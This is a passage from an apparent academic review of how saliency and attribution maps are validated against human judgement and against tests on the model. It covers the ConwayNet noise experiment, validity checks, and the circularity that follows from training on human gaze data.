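A measure that succeeds with a patch may not succeed with other kinds of evidence. For example, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that a network that detects computer-generated pictures responds to faint texture patterns across the whole image, so no compact region is the correct answer. Researchers who plant a cue also know where to look. People who don't know that the cue exists may not recognise it in a map, which is the concern in the title of the 2022 paper.

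### Saliency and reliance in ConwayNet

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) gives an example of a map that looks right while the network relies on something else. Cohen and Gilmore added a fixed rule, adapted from the Game of Life, to every layer of several networks. The rule strengthens or weakens each unit according to the activity around it. In networks trained to read handwritten digits, gradient maps then fell mostly on the digit, as people would expect.

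To test reliance without using gradients, they replaced digit pixels with random noise and, in a separate test, did the same to an equal number of background pixels. The table shows the accuracy after each replacement.

| Network | Noise on the digit | Noise on the background | Where the gradient is larger, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with the rule | 60.5% | 96.3% | Digit, about 13 times |
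| Convolutional, without it | 74.4% | 67.0% | Digit, about 3 times |
| Fully connected, with the rule | 85.3% | 79.8% | Digit |

In the convolutional network with the rule, the map and the noise test agree. In the fully connected network, whose units each receive input from the whole image, noise on the background did more damage than noise on the digit, although the map favoured the digit. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the gradient's path through the added rule, the fully connected network's map fell to practically zero. The map therefore came from the rule, which is most sensitive near the strokes of the digit whatever the network has learned. Blocking the same path in the convolutional network made its map concentrate slightly more on the digit.

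The ordinary convolutional network shows a milder version of the same mismatch. Its gradient was also larger on the digit, but background noise still did more damage.

In these cases the gradient correctly described the effect of tiny changes, but it does not measure reliance. The noise test also has a weakness, because handwritten digits normally have a plain black background and noise there may look like extra strokes. The gap of 5.5 percentage points for the fully connected network is too small to show that it relies mainly on the background, but it does show that one should not infer reliance on the digit from the map.

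### Human judgement as a standard

The best argument for using human judgement is that it can expose a fault nobody suspected. The network that relied on coloured squares was 99.6 per cent accurate on images like those it had learned from, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. But its highest gradient lay on the digit in only 4.8 per cent of images, compared with 69.9 per cent for the other network. Bang and colleagues could have found this without knowing about the squares, as long as they knew that a person would look at the digit. Because both networks had the same design and were tested with the same measure, the difference had to come from what they had learned. However, no person marked the images in this experiment. The researchers instead treated every pixel of the digit as the human answer, which is reasonable for digits but less so for a street scene.

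Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Correct labels are no better as a test, since they describe what the model should do, and a good explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, treating plausibility as something an explainer may want, for example to persuade, and calling the pursuit of plausible AI explanations an ethical issue.

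Practical evidence also suggests that plausible maps may not usually be faithful. In the breast-scan study, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the malignant lesion when there was one, yet their deletion scores differed widely. Morcos and Leavitt describe an experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures. In a later study with new images, the benefit was weak. If plausible maps were usually faithful, they should have helped more.

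Plausibility and faithfulness may still be somewhat correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them for explanations that language models write about their own answers, but the sample was small, and GPT-4o, not people, judged plausibility.

Human judgements can be evidence about a measure, although the objection is right that agreement with people does not prove faithfulness. Suppose a behavioural test indicates that a network relies on the same object as people do, raising the probability of a human-like model from 0.6 to 0.95. In the earlier example, disagreement would then lower the probability that the measure is valid from 0.5 to 0.25, rather than to 0.39. The human data become more informative because the test has largely settled whether the model is human-like.

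The objection also doesn't affect a separate use of human judgement. Finding out whether the same things are salient to a model as to people requires human data.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists who develop tests face a similar problem because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They use two checks that also apply to salience measures. A new anxiety test should correlate with other anxiety tests (convergent validity) but not too highly with tests of something else, such as reading ability (discriminant validity).

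For convergent validity, a measure's ranking should agree with other evidence about what the model uses, such as deletion tests, planted cues and changes to internal activations (for example, swapping concepts along directions from the Jacobian lens). This evidence has to be independent of the measure. An occlusion map made with grey squares will do well in a deletion test that also uses grey squares because the two calculations are nearly the same.

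Faithfulness tests do not always agree. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test, but in an occlusion test it did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary between models and tasks. Researchers who find such a conflict should say which property each test measured rather than average the results.

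A measure has discriminant validity if it captures something beyond edges, position, size or word frequency. Partial correlation can test this. When it was used to control for centre bias, GBVS lost most of its agreement with gaze, while spectral residual kept most of it.

A map should also change when the picture or the question changes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* notes that studies often print a few maps as illustrations, so readers cannot tell whether a map is informative or just reflects a general bias toward certain positions. Scoring each map against the human data for a different picture would reveal such a bias.

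### Circularity after training on human gaze

Agreement loses most of its value as evidence when the model was trained to produce it. For example, Knights trained a transformer on human fixation maps, so its closer match to human fixations shows mainly that the training worked.

In the probability example, suppose training makes agreement 95 per cent likely whether or not the measure is valid. Agreement then leaves the probability of validity unchanged at 0.5.

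Knights concludes that the training makes the transformer easier to interpret, because psychological concepts such as a preference for living things can now describe its attention maps. This conclusion needs evidence that the maps also describe what the model uses to make its decisions. Knights presents the practically unchanged classification accuracy as an advantage, but the same result would be expected if training had changed only the maps. A deletion test before and after training could show whether the basis of the model's decisions changed too. If the model had come to rely on the regions people look at, covering those regions should impair classification more after training than before.

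The same problem arises with tests on the model. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion scores, so good scores are not independent evidence that the method is faithful. A planted cue would be a fairer test.

### Claims that each pattern of results supports

In the table, "tests on the model" means deletion tests with several replacements and tests with planted cues that the model has been shown to use. Every claim applies only to the kind of material and task that the researcher tested.

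| Comparison with people | Other results | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The measure beats simple baselines and passes the tests on the model | The measure tracks what the model uses, and the model's salience resembles people's |
| Agreement | Edges, position or word frequency match people equally well | The measure and people may share a simple cue |
| Agreement | An untrained network matches people equally well | The agreement does not depend on what the model learned |
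| Agreement | The measure fails the tests on the model | The measure is plausible but a poor guide to what the model uses |
| Agreement | Someone trained the model on the same kind of human data | The training succeeded |
| Disagreement | The measure passes the tests on the model, and the human data are reliable | The model's salience differs from people's |
| Disagreement | The measure misses a cue that the model demonstrably uses | The measure is at fault, and the model may or may not resemble people |
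| Disagreement | Nobody has tested the measure on the model | At least one of the two claims is probably false, but the result does not show which |
| Either | The tests on the model conflict with one another | The measure captures only the properties whose tests it passed |
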